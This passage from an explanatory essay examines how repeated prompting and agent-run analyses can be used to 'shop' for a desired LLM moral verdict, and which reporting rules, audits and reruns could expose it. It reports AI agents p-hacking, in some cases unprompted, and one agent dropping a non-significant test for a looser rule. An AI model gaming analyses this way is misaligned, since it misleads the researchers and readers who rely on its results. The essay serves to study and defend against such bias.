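Opinions alone had less effect in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (February 2026). Bertran, Fogliato and Wu ran agents 4,946 times on three datasets, including one on whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Telling the agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible changed their conclusions only modestly. But agents explicitly encouraged to explore in the style of p-hacking supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told it was implausible. Miao and colleagues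 may have found a stronger effect of opinion because their agents had to fit 100 models and pick one, which gave bias more chances to affect the result.

Bertran and colleagues also used an AI auditor, which read the full transcript of every run and passed 3,303 of them. It rejected 53 to 57% of the runs in which agents had been told to seek confirmation, compared with 21 to 23% of the others. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap in conclusions but did not eliminate it. The two studies differ in several ways, but together they suggest that readers can learn more from a full record of the search than from the resulting report.

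### What carries over to moral verdicts

Neither study tested moral verdicts, but the same process could easily occur with them. An agent trying to get the verdict "permissible" could notice in the first round that affirmative questions make it more likely, write more of them in the second, and finish with a framing that looks fair on its own. An agent may do this without being asked, since Thomas and colleagues cite work in which automated research systems frequently p-hacked without human direction.

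The percentages from both studies don't apply to moral verdicts, because the agents worked with fixed data, whereas each new moral framing produces new answers. This may give an agent more chances to find a desired result, but if the model's answers stay steady, trying more framings will make little difference. Review would also be harder, because people who disagree about assisted dying may also disagree about which facts a fair question should mention, while statisticians share some standards for what counts as a serious error.

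*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* is a closer parallel, because its configurations changed what the models answered. It reports 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency for estimates to shift towards a number seen earlier. Some versions showed a stronger effect than is usual in people, while others showed no effect or a reversed one. A researcher could have reported either conclusion from a defensible version.

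Agents can also introduce bias when they put the result into words. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), a prompt stating a belief in the hypothesis hardly changed two agents' estimates but flipped one agent's conclusion. In one run, that agent set aside the test its own analysis called for, which was non-significant, and used a looser rule. Readers can catch this if they have the estimates. A moral verdict has no such estimate behind it, so readers need the model's replies and the rule for sorting them.

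### Comparing a verdict with the full map

Agents can map the possible analyses as cheaply as they can search them. Miao and colleagues used agents with pro, anti and neutral personas to produce over 6,000 specifications for the immigration question, of which 4,392 survived review. The map cost about $100, and 71% of its estimates were negative.

To show how unusual a published result is, they propose the m-value:

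m = 2 × the smaller of (share of specifications at or below the result, share at or above it)

If researchers picked analyses at random from the map, about 5% of their results would have an m-value below 0.05. The share was 13.5% among the analyses that human teams reported and 40% among the statistically significant ones. This is consistent with selective reporting, though the human teams may also have had good reasons to choose analyses that the agents rarely tried.

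The m-value is less useful for a moral verdict that splits into two groups. In the invented study with 24 framings, if a campaigner reports the highest share, 99%, its m-value is 2 × 1/24 = 0.083. This is the lowest m-value possible with 24 framings, so a map needs more than 40 framings for any result to fall below 0.05. If the campaigner instead reports the framing that gave 59%, the m-value is 1, the least suspicious value possible, because half the framings gave at least that share. Yet the other half gave the opposite verdict. Readers can use the m-value to detect an exaggerated share, but they need the whole curve to see that the verdict is split.

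A map also depends on the agents that make it. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt theirs with another company's model, the two maps agreed on 93% of the results flagged as extreme. Agents with opposing personas could write the framings for moral questions, which would help when no real opponent is willing to take part. Only these agents should get personas, because giving one to the model under test would change its task.

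### What the disclosure rules require

Researchers often leave out the information that would reveal a search. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) examined 286 papers and found that few explained how the researchers had built and refined their prompts. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found that researchers reported prompts and answer-extraction methods inconsistently. It warns that readers can't judge bias unless researchers say which outputs they discarded.

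In July 2026, Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The checklist, GUIDE-LLM, has 14 items, including the exact model version, the prompts, the settings and number of runs, any human checks, any filtering of the output, and the code that sent the requests. No item covers how many prompts researchers tried or discarded.

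A panel of 80 experts voted on the items, and an item needed more than two-thirds of the votes to be required. Conversation transcripts received 66.2%, one vote too few, and the reasons for the prompt design received only 36.2%. Both are now optional, although they would help readers detect verdict-shopping more than most of the required items would. Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could game a study through careful prompting, and say that preregistration may be needed.

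Researchers fill in the GUIDE-LLM checklist themselves. Its instructions let them write "N/A" where an item doesn't apply, and describe full reporting as an ideal, not a requirement. One of the examples on its website is a study of gender and pronoun bias in models' moral judgments. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), another study of models themselves, also includes the checklist.

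A completed checklist can still leave it unclear which model version a study used. The checklist in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) gives a model version as "chatgpt-4o-latest", with a snapshot date of 27 March 2025 and access from March to June. The word "latest" suggests an alias for whichever version is newest, so readers can't be sure that one version produced all the output.

Crainic and colleagues varied six choices in their study of simulated voters and, because researchers often don't disclose these choices, propose a Prompt Specification Reporting Standard. Reporting all six would help readers see which of the defensible prompts a researcher used, but not which others the researcher had tried.

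In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ask for new experiments as well as disclosure. They study simulations in which models play people who interact. In a follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), two copies of GPT-5.2 played a game in which each could cooperate or betray the other. They cooperated 98.2% of the time when their character was described in a paragraph, but 23.0% when the same description was a bulleted list. For DeepSeek-V3.2, changing the format changed the cooperation rate by at most 7.7 percentage points.

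The Social Simulation Audit Card has five steps. Researchers state their claim, list the changes they will test and whether each is relevant to it, and register those changes along with the results that would uphold the claim. They then report how sensitive the results were and limit the claim accordingly. An audit ends with the claim labelled robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive. A claim that a model accepts assisted dying would be scope-limited if the model accepted it only when relatives applied no pressure, and implementation-sensitive if the verdict changed with the order of the options.

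| Proposal | What a reader can verify | What the reader has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| GUIDE-LLM checklist | The reported prompt gives the reported verdict share, while the model is available | The number of other prompts tried |
| Prompt Specification Reporting Standard | The same, if the full prompt is also public | The number of other prompts tried |
| Social Simulation Audit Card | The results cover every registered change, if the plan is public | The absence of private tests before registration |

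The first two proposals mainly help readers repeat a result, which is weak protection against verdict-shopping because a shopped verdict often repeats.

### Who can demand the full record

A full record would contain every framing tried, including pilots, with all the replies and the provider's request logs. Journal editors can require it from academic authors and refuse to publish without it, but preprints can appear without any editor having asked for it. Funders and universities can make it a condition of their support. Editors could also ask for the provider's usage statement. If a paper reports 2,400 calls and the statement shows 26,000, the authors need to explain the difference. A statement showing few calls proves little, because the authors may have used a second account.

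Rules are harder to enforce against developers who report on their own models. They can run as many private tests as they like, and they have the next model before anyone else, so a plan to use an unreleased model doesn't restrict them. A regulator with the power to compel documents can demand their test records, and a large customer, such as a hospital choosing a model to advise its staff, can require them by contract. An auditor hired by the developer sees only what the developer agrees to show.

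When an advocate quotes a model's verdict in a dispute, the options for enforcing disclosure depend on where the dispute takes place. In a lawsuit, the opposing party can ask the court to order disclosure of the record behind the verdict. A newspaper editor can decline to print the verdict without the record, and a legislative committee can ask a witness for it. Nobody can demand it from someone posting on social media, but opponents can still test the model themselves, and readers can disregard a verdict that comes without a record.

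Private users who keep asking until they get permission can mislead only themselves. They may still take the advice seriously, since van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite research in which some users trusted a model's moral advice as much as a person's, or more. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) found that social framing alone can shift a model's moral answers, including in harmful directions. Training models to be steadier may not help, since the small model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained became steadier but accepted the user's framing in 7.5% of posts, up from 5.2%.

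Outsiders should not have a general right to read such conversations, because the loss of privacy would be worse than the problem. But anyone the user tries to persuade can ask to see them. If the person who wrote about the tea tells their girlfriend that a chatbot found no fault, she can ask for the whole conversation and give the same chatbot her side. An employer can require a record when someone uses a model for a decision at work, but when a user acts alone, only the user can count the attempts.

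### Reruns, agreed specifications and their cost

Sending a published prompt 400 times costs about $1 at the prices above but only checks whether the report is accurate. Running 24 new framings 100 times each costs about $6 and can show whether the published verdict was unusual. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that researchers release all their materials together, so that independent teams can also run the study on other models and later versions.

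AI agents can do much of this work. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) applied agent-run multiverses to published papers and showed how far the new estimates departed from the published ones. But it didn't name the papers, so people who rely on one of them can't find out how far its estimates were from the new ones.

Reruns can also show how much a written description leaves open. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) tells its AI analysts that a verbal claim rarely determines a single analysis. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the football study and let them fill in the rest. The estimates clustered around the team's own, so the undocumented choices mattered little. For a moral verdict, agents could write their own prompts from a description of the published framing, without seeing its text. If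 the verdicts varied widely, the description would be too vague to support the claim.

A critic could also rerun the study with one set of framings after another and publish the first set that overturned the result. A rerun therefore needs the same record as the original study.

Opponents can avoid this by agreeing in advance on the framings and on the result that would defeat the claim. The main cost is their time. If two opponents and a neutral chair each spend ten hours at $50 an hour, the agreement costs $1,500, 250 times as much as the $6 run. That is reasonable for a verdict that may influence a law or a hospital's policy, but excessive for a blog post. Ye and colleagues similarly want the strongest audits for claims about policy and allow lighter ones for exploratory work. The opponents could reuse their framings on later models, although developers might have trained those models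 on any published framings.

Journals could save money by checking a random sample of papers. Suppose a journal reruns one paper in ten with new framings, and each rerun exposes a shopped verdict 80% of the time. A researcher who shops for a verdict in one paper has an 8% chance of exposure, but one who does so in ten papers has a 57% chance of being exposed at least once. Spot checks would do more to deter researchers who publish often than a campaigner who needs only one headline. But the campaigner's opponents have good reason to pay for the $6 rerun themselves.
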